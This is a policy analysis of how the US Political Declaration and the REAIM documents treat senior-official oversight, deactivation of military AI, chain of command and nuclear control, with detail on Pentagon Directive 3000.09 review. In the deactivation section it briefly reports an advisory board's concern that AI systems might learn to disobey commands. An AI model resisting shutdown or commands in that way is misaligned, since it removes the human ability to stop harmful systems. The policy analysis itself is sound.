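# What the Multilateral Declarations on Military AI Say About Senior Officials, Deactivation and Command

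## The four texts and what each says about authority

Since 2023, groups of states have endorsed four non-binding texts on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The United States launched one of them, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. The other three are the outcome documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM): the REAIM Call to Action (The Hague, 2023), the REAIM Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) and the REAIM Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, 2026). A state endorses such a text by publicly associating itself with it, which is a political commitment and doesn't involve signing or ratifying a treaty.

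The Declaration covers much more than autonomous weapons. It applies to "military AI capabilities", which, according to Steene and Jenks's (2023) commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, include weapons, decision-support tools, software that fuses intelligence data, and programs for payroll, recruitment and promotion. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, worked on the Declaration, so the commentary is good evidence of what its American drafters meant, but other endorsing states are free to read the text differently.

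When software takes over part of a military task, people still have to decide whether to build and field the system, when to use it and when to switch it off. Four kinds of clause in these texts relate to those decisions. They cover senior officials, deactivating a system, the chain of command (the line of people who pass on orders and answer for carrying them out) and human control of nuclear weapons. Only the February 2023 version of the Declaration contains all four, and no state besides the United States publicly endorsed that version.

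### The Political Declaration

The US State Department unveiled the first version on 16 February 2023, the second day of the Hague summit. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, traces the declaration's content to principles that the US Defense Department and NATO had already adopted for themselves. The State Department turned these principles into twelve guidelines for all states. When the note appeared on 30 October 2023, the United States had not announced any endorsing states. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, calls this the draft's main failing.

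Meanwhile, American officials negotiated the wording with other governments, mostly over single words, according to Depp. The revised text has ten measures, lettered A to J. Steene and Jenks credit it to civilian and military staff of the US Departments of Defense and State, along with allies and partners. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the revised text to 9 November 2023, although Vice President Harris had announced the first endorsements on 1 November. Because other states endorsed the November text, "the Declaration" refers to that version unless the February text is named.

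Support for the US declaration grew quickly and then slowly. Steene and Jenks count 32 states on 1 November 2023. Depp counts 31 at the launch, which is the same figure without the United States. Later that month, Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 45 countries had joined, and *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Defense Department news item of 22 November, gave the State Department's total as 47. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's notice, gives 54 at the time of the endorsing states' first meeting in March 2024. The latest count appears to be "almost 60 nations", from remarks by Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks aired on 29 October 2024 and reported in DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024).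 DefenseScoop lists Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia, Israel and New Zealand among the later arrivals.

### The three REAIM documents

The Hague summit grew out of a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament which, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* recounts that the Netherlands organized the summit with South Korea and prepared its substance through regional consultations with states, exchanges with industry and an expert workshop. At the close, on 16 February 2023, the Dutch foreign minister announced the 25-point Call to Action, which is much looser than a treaty. The United States presented its own text, the Declaration, at the same event, and neither document refers to the other.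 The Declaration is for states, while the Call to Action and its two successors also invite companies, universities and civil society to join.

Sources disagree on how many states endorsed the Call to Action. Just Security and the *American Journal of International Law* note both give 57, while DutchNews reported 60 at the time and the website WebJosh reported "over 60". Just Security puts 80 states at the governmental roundtable, and Courthouse News reported that twenty of the states attending had not signed by that Thursday. That leaves 60, so the press figure may be a round number. The safer figure is 57, which comes from two legal publications that also name some of the states that did not endorse it, including Brazil, India and South Africa.

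South Korea's foreign and defence ministries ran the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Its Blueprint for Action has twenty points. The foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), dated 12 September, gives the number of supporting states as 61. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 63. Two late endorsements would explain the difference, but neither source mentions any.

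Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Pathways to Action were meant to put the principles of The Hague and Seoul into practice. They are more detailed than either predecessor but drew less support. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Dawn, counted 35 signatories at the close, out of 85 states attending. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, put the count at 40 by 26 February. The Spanish foreign ministry's undated running list has 45 names and appears on its page for the document, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The fall from Seoul is therefore smaller than the first reports suggested, but still more than a quarter.

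The United States has endorsed three of the four texts: its own Declaration, the Call to Action and the Blueprint. It declined to endorse the Pathways, at a time of strained relations with its European allies. China has endorsed only the Call to Action. The Reuters report wrongly says that China stayed out in 2023 as well. Just Security counts every permanent member of the UN Security Council among the Call's supporters except Russia, which the organizers had not invited, and RSIS and Courthouse News both name China. China has therefore endorsed human responsibility and human oversight in general terms, but no clause in these texts on senior officials, deactivation, chains of command or nuclear decisions.

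### Stages of a system's life, and two kinds of authority

The Declaration distinguishes development, deployment and use but doesn't define them. The only terms it explains are artificial intelligence and autonomy. In ordinary military usage, development is building a system, deployment is putting it into service, and use is employing it in an operation. For example, engineers and procurement staff develop a program that recommends targets to a headquarters. A ministry or a service command deploys it by issuing it to units. An officer uses it by acting on one of its recommendations or rejecting it. Different people may have authority at each stage, without any contact between them.

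The clause on senior officials covers only two of the stages. Under paragraph C, states should have their senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" AI capabilities with high-consequence applications during development and deployment. Steene and Jenks note that the clause omits the use stage, and for that they refer to the paragraphs on legal compliance, appropriate care and training. A state can therefore follow paragraph C fully without any senior official taking part in a decision to strike.

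The verb "oversee" matters as much. To oversee an activity is to supervise it, which may mean no more than reading reports and asking questions. To authorize it is to give permission it needs to go ahead. A minister who receives a quarterly briefing on a drone program oversees it, at least weakly, while a minister whose signature is required before the drones can enter service authorizes them. An overseer may also have the power to approve, as the Pentagon's senior reviewers of certain autonomous weapons do, but that power has to come from another rule because the word "oversee" does not imply it.

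The Declaration uses the word "approve" once, in paragraph G, which concerns the training of personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI. The clause implies that somebody approves the use but does not specify who or at what rank. Steene and Jenks read the clause as referring to operators, commanders or both.

### Which clauses appear where

The table's entries for the February version are based on the wording reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. A "yes" means that the subject appears in the text, even if the clause is weak.

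| Text | Senior officials | Deactivation | Chain of command | Human control of nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Yes (paragraph C) | Yes (paragraph J) | Yes (opening paragraph) | No |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes (paragraph 5) |
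| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | No | No | Yes (paragraphs 13 and 20) | No |

The nuclear clause has twice been proposed or adopted and then dropped. In February 2023 the United States proposed that states keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November text omitted the clause because, Depp explains, many of the prospective signatories thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimize them. The Blueprint restored nearly the same words in 2024 and added a reference to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which may have eased that worry. The Pathways then left the subject out. RSIS finds this unsurprising because, it argues, nuclear-armed states want no conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That can only be part of the explanation, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States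 had already promised human control in almost identical terms in a joint statement that Depp quotes, and the United States went on to endorse the Blueprint with the clause in it.

A few passages in the REAIM documents touch on command, deactivation and senior officials, but none of them gives a senior official authority to switch off a deployed system. The Blueprint mentions command and control in a list of military activities that AI could transform. The Pathways mention decommissioning, which means retiring a system at the end of its life, not switching off a deployed system that misbehaves. They also encourage states to designate a national focal point, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Despite the senior-sounding title, the job is to coordinate between departments, help put responsible practices into effect and handle international cooperation. The paragraph gives the focal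 point no authority over any particular system.

The REAIM documents refer to humans in general rather than to named officials. In the Call to Action, the endorsers undertake to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. They also stress human oversight of the use of AI systems, while noting that people have limited time and capacity for it. The Blueprint adds that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and that appropriate human involvement should include measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The Pathways extend accountability to omissions as well as actions, and say that decision-support systems should support human judgement without replacing it. A government that endorsed these documents could hardly blame an algorithm for an unlawful strike. But none of the clauses fixes the level at which a human must decide,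 so the government could still leave every decision about AI to a captain or to a cabinet.

The Declaration says senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications," which it indicates include weapon systems, but it doesn't define the term further. The Blueprint is more specific, listing five possible "high impact applications": AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It recommends "particular policy attention" for them but doesn't assign responsibility for them to anyone.

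None of these texts uses the phrase "relevant senior officials". Only the Declaration mentions senior officials, and neither of its versions calls them "relevant". The only people it describes that way are "personnel". Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care (paragraph E), and relevant defense personnel should be able to audit how a system was developed (paragraph F). Steene and Jenks explain that the Declaration includes the qualifier because the staff who develop, deploy and use a given system are not all the same people. The Blueprint and the Pathways also use "relevant personnel", in clauses about understanding a system's outputs and taking part in its development and testing.

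Paragraph C applies to senior officials and covers military AI only up to deployment. Paragraph E also covers use, but it applies to staff of any rank. Merging the two expressions would suggest that states have promised to involve senior officials in the use of military AI, which no state has done in any of the four texts.

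## Oversight by senior officials and the Pentagon review behind it

Paragraph C of the Declaration, a single sentence of 29 words, has an American background. Soon after the launch in February 2023, the State Department told the news site Breaking Defense in written answers that the Declaration builds on existing policy and practice at the US Defense Department. Paragraph C is much less demanding than the closest Pentagon practice, the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, in which three top officials have to approve certain weapons twice.

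### The wording of paragraph C

The clause doesn't specify a rank or office for the "senior officials", or whether they are civilians or soldiers. A deputy defense minister, a general or the head of a procurement agency would all qualify. The officials don't have to be independent of the program either, so a general building a drone fleet could also supervise it.

Senior officials are to "effectively and appropriately oversee" the systems. Steene and Jenks interpret this as more than a minister's general oversight of a whole defense establishment, and say officials should look at AI capabilities "more specifically and particularly". Steene had reason to know the American practice well, having worked in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, one of the officials who carry out senior review.

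A critic could argue that the word "effectively" in paragraph C implies some power over a program that is going wrong, since officials who can't change anything are hard to describe as effective overseers. The argument is fair, but it doesn't establish a veto, because an official can also be effective by reporting a fault to a minister who has the power to fix it. The declaration also reserves the word "approve" for paragraph G. "Appropriately" supports a weaker reading, because it lets each state decide how much oversight suits a given system and its own institutions.

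Some descriptions of the Declaration obscure this point. Steene and Jenks quote one in which high-consequence applications should "undergo senior-level review". A review ends in a result, which oversight need not do, so a reader who knew only that description would reasonably conclude that endorsing states had promised something like the Pentagon's procedure.

Paragraph C does not mention use, and the paragraphs that Steene and Jenks cite for that stage (B, E and G) don't give senior officials a role in it. A state might meet paragraph B, on legality, through legal reviews, channels for reporting violations or training in the law of armed conflict. The training in paragraph G is partly meant to counter automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendations without thinking about them. A state could let a well-trained lieutenant make every decision about using a system without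 breaching these paragraphs.

The line between developing software and using it isn't very clear. Engineers often keep changing an AI system after units have started to use it, and each new version is arguably further development for the officials to oversee. Paragraph I, on testing, mentions "continuously updating" capabilities, but paragraph C doesn't, so a state could take the view that its officials' job ended when it issued the first version.

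The Declaration doesn't define "high-consequence applications". A state could count an application as high-consequence if its failure would do serious harm. Steene and Jenks approach testing this way, saying that tests should be more rigorous when the possible failure is worse. But a system can also have large consequences when it works properly. A program that triples the number of targets a headquarters can attack in a day changes the course of a campaign even if it never makes a mistake. Each endorsing state can choose its own test, which gives it considerable control over how many systems its senior officials have to review.

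The sentence ends by including "such weapon systems", but neither the introduction nor paragraphs A to C mention weapon systems before that point, so it is unclear what "such" refers to. It could mean weapon systems with high-consequence applications, in which case a state could classify some AI-enabled weapons as low-consequence and leave them out. It could also mean any weapon system that uses AI, as in paragraph E, which covers "weapon systems incorporating such capabilities". Every AI-enabled weapon would then count as high-consequence. If the drafters added "such" on purpose, they probably meant the narrower class, since the earlier version said only "weapon systems". Steene and Jenks don't discuss the point, and the word may just be an editing slip.

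### Changes since the February version

Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced the February wording, and the official text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has the November wording. The revision kept the officials and the stages the same and changed the rest.

| Element | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "senior officials" | "senior officials" |
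| Task | "oversee" | "effectively and appropriately oversee" |
| Stages | development and deployment | development and deployment |
| Systems | "all military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications" | "military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications" |
| Weapons | "weapon systems" | "such weapon systems" |

The February clause covered "all" such systems, so a state whose officials failed to oversee one dangerous system would plainly have fallen short. Under the November wording, the state could reply that its officials oversee such systems in general. The adverbs in the November wording partly make up for this, because critics can cite them to object to nominal oversight. On balance, though, the revision gave endorsing states more leeway. Depp describes negotiators haggling over single words, which fits these changes but doesn't explain them.

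Paragraph E also changed, which matters because it has to address part of what paragraph C leaves open. The February text said that the care personnel should take included "appropriate levels of human judgment". The November text still calls for care but omits that phrase. Paragraph G still mentions "context-informed judgments", but as the purpose of training. The omitted phrase is nearly identical to the central standard of Directive 3000.09, so the revision moved the Declaration a little further from its American background on the use of weapons too.

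### How senior review works

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The next version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department unveiled the Declaration. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that this was "not a major policy change" and that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. The revision mostly made the procedure easier to follow. According to a later Breaking Defense article, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flow chart for program officials and a new working group to help them through the procedure.

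A program office first has to determine whether its system is autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank doesn't. If an operator fires a missile at a tank column on a screen, the missile is semi-autonomous even though it steers itself to the target. A missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

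Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, provided that they have no mode in which the military intends them to function autonomously. The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons:

- Weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only materiel (equipment, such as incoming missiles) as targets.
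- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again with an operator supervising and only materiel as targets.
- Systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming its electronics.

An exempt weapon is still subject to the Pentagon's ordinary procurement rules. Officials should also document why it is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. This documentation is important because the exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do.

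Every other autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Formal development starts fairly late, so engineers can do research and early design work without senior approval. In the largest programs it starts at "Milestone B", a fixed point in US procurement, and in others after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations. It doesn't include tests, exercises or experiments, but a prototype used in war counts as fielded.

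| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of it over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
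| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the system under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

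The officials examine designs and plans before development and evidence before fielding. The table leaves out several of their checks. Before development, they also verify that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for input. They check that the design and the planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they verify that trained operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system, a subject the Declaration covers in paragraph J. At both stages, they check that an AI-enabled weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

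The directive's glossary defines "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. This is a lower standard than the lowest possible risk, which the military could achieve by never firing.

The directive requires all three approvals, so any one of the officials can stop a weapon by refusing. The flow chart's instruction in that case is "Do not develop or field the system." If the military later makes substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, the weapon has to go through both reviews again. The main way around the process is a waiver. In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review and its criteria.

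Like paragraph C, senior review mostly doesn't cover how weapons are used. The officials approve a type of weapon but don't take part in decisions about its later strikes. Those decisions belong to the combatant commanders, who direct American forces in a region or for a particular function, and to their subordinates. However, a combatant commander who wants to use an exempt weapon in a way that the exemption doesn't cover must get specific approval through senior review. For instance, a ship's defensive gun might fire at incoming missiles without senior review, but the commander couldn't have it select human targets on its own until the Pentagon officials had agreed.

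Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for leaving unclear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is and who determines it. The first criticism is right, and it applies equally to "appropriately" in paragraph C. The directive partly answers the second, because the reviewing officials have to verify that a weapon allows enough human judgment, so they effectively decide for the weapons they review. For exempt weapons, the military services have to apply the same vague standard themselves.

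It's also hard to know how strict the officials are in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Without that information, outsiders can judge the written rules but can't tell whether senior review regularly stops bad designs or approves nearly everything.

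### What the Declaration left out

Paragraph C includes very little of this procedure. Unlike the directive, it does not name the offices that decide, set the two points at which they must do so, or list what they have to verify. It also has no rule for modified systems and specifies no consequence if the officials object.

Some of the loss was unavoidable because endorsing states have very different defense ministries, and many have no equivalent of a Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or of three separate under secretaries. Steene and Jenks therefore offer American senior review as an example of how a state could follow paragraph C, not as the standard. But the Declaration also omits the approval requirement, which the drafters could have kept without naming American offices. The clause could have said that each state should name an official who must approve any high-consequence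 system before it enters service, and a small ministry could do that as easily as the Pentagon.

Many of the directive's criteria also appear elsewhere in the Declaration. Legal reviews are in paragraph B, auditable methods in F, training in G, testing in I and safeguards against failure in J. Under the directive, though, Pentagon officials must verify that the legal review, training and tests are in order before a weapon can go ahead. The Declaration lists these as separate measures and does not require senior officials to check any of them, so those officials could oversee a well-tested weapon without ever seeing the test results.

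Paragraph C is broader in scope than Directive 3000.09. The directive applies only to weapon systems and excludes mines, cyber capabilities, and unarmed vehicles and aircraft. Paragraph C covers every military AI capability with a high-consequence application, whether or not it is part of a weapon. The directive is therefore an incomplete example even for the United States. The State Department told Breaking Defense that the country had committed to fulfilling all the practices in the Declaration and had published policies on how it was doing so. For high-consequence AI outside weapons, support for that claim has to come from something other than Directive 3000.09.

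### A loitering munition and a targeting tool

A loitering munition and a targeting program show how differently the two sets of rules work. Suppose a state is building both. The munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. The program analyzes drone video and intercepted signals and gives a headquarters a ranked list of possible targets, and officers there decide which to attack.

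| System | US senior review | Paragraph C |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition whose operator selects every target | No, because it is semi-autonomous | Yes, unless the state classifies it as low-consequence |
| Loitering munition that can select its own targets | Yes, before formal development and before fielding | Yes |
| Program that proposes targets to a headquarters | No, because it isn't a weapon system | Probably, but the state decides |

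The munition needs senior review if it can choose its own targets, even if the operator has a button to call off an attack. The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense, and this munition searches for targets. A version that lets the operator either pick each target or leave the choice to the munition also needs senior review.

The directive's flow chart lets a munition that could choose its own targets skip senior review if the military intends to use it only in a semi-autonomous way, with an operator choosing the targets. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons can run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine. Such a weapon avoids senior review only because of an instruction to soldiers, which a commander under pressure might want to change. The directive forbids commanders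 to do so without senior approval, but nothing in the machine would stop them.

The targeting program does not require senior review, even though its recommendations may lead to far more deaths than any single munition. If engineers built the same software into a weapon, the directive would apply, but the weapon would still be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the targets. Some people in Washington want to close this gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating a software "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack, as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*,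 Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

Under paragraph C, the targeting program should have senior oversight if it is a high-consequence application. It almost certainly is one, because people may die when it is wrong. A reluctant state could reply that the program only gives advice and that officers make the decisions. That reply is weak because the Declaration recognizes in paragraph G that people may defer too readily to a machine, but no definition in the text rules it out.

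Suppose the state wants to do as little as it can. It classifies the targeting program as low-consequence but accepts that it can't classify the munition that way, because the munition is built to kill. It appoints a deputy minister and a general to oversee the munition. They receive one written report during development and another when the army starts issuing the munition to units, and each time they hold a meeting where they can ask questions. Neither has to sign anything, no one publishes the reports, and the munition goes into service even if they object.

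That would probably satisfy the words of paragraph C, though on Steene and Jenks's reading, much less would not. The officials have to know about this particular munition, because a minister's general responsibility for the armed forces isn't enough. Their oversight could hardly count as effective if they found a serious fault and nobody had a duty to respond. At a minimum, then, senior officials must know about the system, receive real information on it and be able to take their concerns to somebody with the power to act. In the United States, an autonomous version of the same munition would need three approvals before formal development and three more before fielding.

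### The order to update the directive

The American procedure may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the US military and intelligence agencies. Section 3(a) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires an annual review of the directive, so the rules on who has to approve a weapon could be reconsidered every year. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. More than ten years passed between the 2012 and 2023 versions.

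The memorandum doesn't mention senior review, and its wording could support either keeping or weakening it. The opening section promises "rigorous oversight" but also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Section 3(a) calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, a term the memorandum defines. The updated directive also has to match the policy in section 2, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official who wanted to speed up procurement could easily describe two rounds of approval by three people as such a barrier. To defend both rounds, another official could cite the provision in section 2 that all AI technologies should be reliable and controllable, since someone has to check that they are.

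Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the order as one to "rewrite" the directive, but the memorandum uses the milder word "update". The memorandum expressly rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, while the directive is only due for revision, so the 2023 rules stay in force until the Pentagon replaces them.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. The reviewing officials currently verify these things, so the letter is a fair list of what a weaker directive might give up. It is evidence of Gallego's worries but doesn't show what the Pentagon was planning.

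NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If this means that a person must choose or confirm each target, it misdescribes the 2023 text. The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it provides a way for officials to approve them. Senior review exists because some American weapons may have no one choosing or confirming each target.

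The September deadline passed without a published update. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, Xinhua reporter Jingjing Tan (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the Pentagon was still revising the directive and that the government had published no new version by late September. No new version had been publicly reported by early December 2026 either. The Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it, but the 2012 and 2023 versions were both public, so a delay seems more likely.

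The same *Washington Post* report, which reaches us second-hand through a Chinese state news agency, contains the best hint of where the revision may be going. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards from a draft text, including human review of targets identified by an AI system. According to the report, several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble these safeguards. This is only weak evidence that the US government may want to drop those provisions, because states often reject in an international text what they accept in their own rules, where they can grant exceptions and change their minds.

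As far as the public record shows, senior review is still required, because the 2023 directive is still current. Nobody outside the government can say whether the next version will keep the review. If the Pentagon abolished it, the United States would lose the main example Steene and Jenks give of how a state can follow paragraph C. But it wouldn't necessarily break its own commitment, since regular briefings for a few senior officials could still count as oversight.

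## The ability to deactivate a system

Paragraph J of the Declaration deals with faults that appear only in the field, which senior officials can miss even if they oversee a system's development and deployment. In February 2023 the United States proposed that states build military AI with a means of switching it off. The November text gives switching a system off only as an example of what a state might do.

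### How paragraph J works

Under paragraph J of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should use "appropriate safeguards" to reduce the risk of "failures in military AI capabilities". Its two examples of safeguards are the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond when a deployed system shows "unintended behavior". The paragraph mentions disengaging or deactivating the system only as an example of such a response.

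Steene and Jenks read the paragraph as applying to all military AI, including systems that have nothing to do with an attack, and it has no threshold like paragraph C's "high-consequence applications". It therefore requires safeguards for a payroll program as well as for a missile. They add that unintended consequences can follow from lawful conduct. For example, a program might recommend bombing a bridge that is a legitimate target, and the strike might cut the army's own supply route. Nobody would have broken the law, but the state should still have had some safeguard against that kind of error.

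The trigger for a response is "unintended behavior", which the Declaration doesn't define. Engineers, commanders and operators may all intend different things. Paragraph H helps a little by calling for military AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", which give people something to compare a system's behavior with. If an army tells a drone to look for trucks and it attacks a farmer's truck, it's hard to say whether that was unintended behavior or just a bad result. If the drone had been told to look for missile launchers in one valley, the attack would clearly be unintended.

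However, harmful behavior isn't always unintended. A system may correctly carry out orders from someone who has no authority to give them, and that wouldn't clearly trigger a response under paragraph J.

The Declaration doesn't define "disengaging" or "deactivating" either. In ordinary usage, disengaging an autopilot stops one automatic function while the aircraft keeps flying, whereas deactivating a machine means switching it off, which could crash a drone in flight. A state could also take milder steps, such as going back to an earlier version of the software or having a person check every output.

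The standard for these safeguards is that they be "appropriate". Steene and Jenks tie this to the consequences of failure, with stringent safeguards for serious consequences and less stringent ones for minor consequences. That's a sensible rule, but it doesn't settle how much weight a state may give to other factors. A government that wanted to leave out an off switch would probably cite the cost of the safeguard, the likelihood of the failure and the military value of a weapon that nobody can stop.

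### From design requirement to example

The idea began as advice to the Pentagon. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed five ethical principles for military AI, which its supporting paper, *AI Principles*, explains. One was that AI systems should be "governable". Engineers should design them to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and to allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they escalate a conflict or otherwise behave in unintended ways once deployed.

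In a footnote, the board considers going further and requiring every AI system to have a means of disabling it completely. It objected that the Pentagon already used ordinary weapons that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", so a stricter rule for AI could constrain the military too much. The board also thought it reasonable to worry that AI systems might learn to disobey commands, and its wording was a compromise between these concerns.

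The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. The final version, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, commits the department to "design and engineer" AI capabilities with the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. It omits the words "human or automated", which were in the board's draft. According to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, attributed most of the differences from the draft to lawyers. But PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes him as saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems.

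NATO adopted a similar but looser principle, "governability", in its 2021 AI strategy. It says AI applications will allow for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", so some ability to intervene is still necessary, but it doesn't have to be a shutdown. The principle also calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction", which neither version of the Declaration's clause mentions. NATO kept governability among its principles when it revised the strategy.

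The February 2023 clause, as reproduced by Inside Unmanned Systems, follows the Pentagon's principle almost word for word. Under the clause, states should "design and engineer" their military AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and "the ability to disengage or deactivate" systems that do not behave as intended. A separate sentence called for "other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures. The November revision merged the two sentences and made the ability to disengage or deactivate a system one of the possible safeguards.

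| Text | Status of deactivation | Who or what deactivates the system |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board proposal, 2019 | Design requirement | A human or the system itself |
| Pentagon principle, 2020 | Design requirement | Not specified |
| NATO principle, 2021 | Example of a step that must be possible | Not specified |
| Declaration, February 2023 | Design requirement | Not specified |
| Declaration, November 2023 | Example of a response, which is itself an example of a safeguard | Not specified |

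Apart from the spelling, the November clause ends with the same words as NATO's: "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior". The drafters may well have borrowed wording that NATO's members had already accepted. Steene and Jenks trace paragraph D, on bias, to the Pentagon's and NATO's principles, but they don't give an origin for paragraph J or explain why it changed.

### What the November wording lets a state omit

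A state that fielded a drone swarm with no means of stopping it would clearly fall short of the February text. Under the November text, the state could argue that its safeguards were thorough testing, trained crews and flights restricted to empty areas, and whether these were "appropriate" would be a matter of opinion.

The change of verb from "design and engineer" to "implement" also gives states more flexibility. A design requirement means engineers have to build the ability into the machine. A state can implement a safeguard without changing the machine, for example by ordering units to stop launching a certain missile after an accident. That would prevent further accidents, but it wouldn't stop a missile already in flight. The looser verb helps states with older equipment, which might be expensive or impossible to rebuild.

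NATO's version would have been a middle course. It doesn't require that users be able to shut a system down, but it does require that they have some way to intervene. The Declaration lists even the ability to respond only as an example, so a state could rely entirely on preventing failures and have no plan for dealing with one.

The revision broadened the clause in one respect. The February text's sentence on other safeguards covered only "serious failures", while the November text covers failures of any size. States now have to consider safeguards for more kinds of failure, but they can choose the safeguards.

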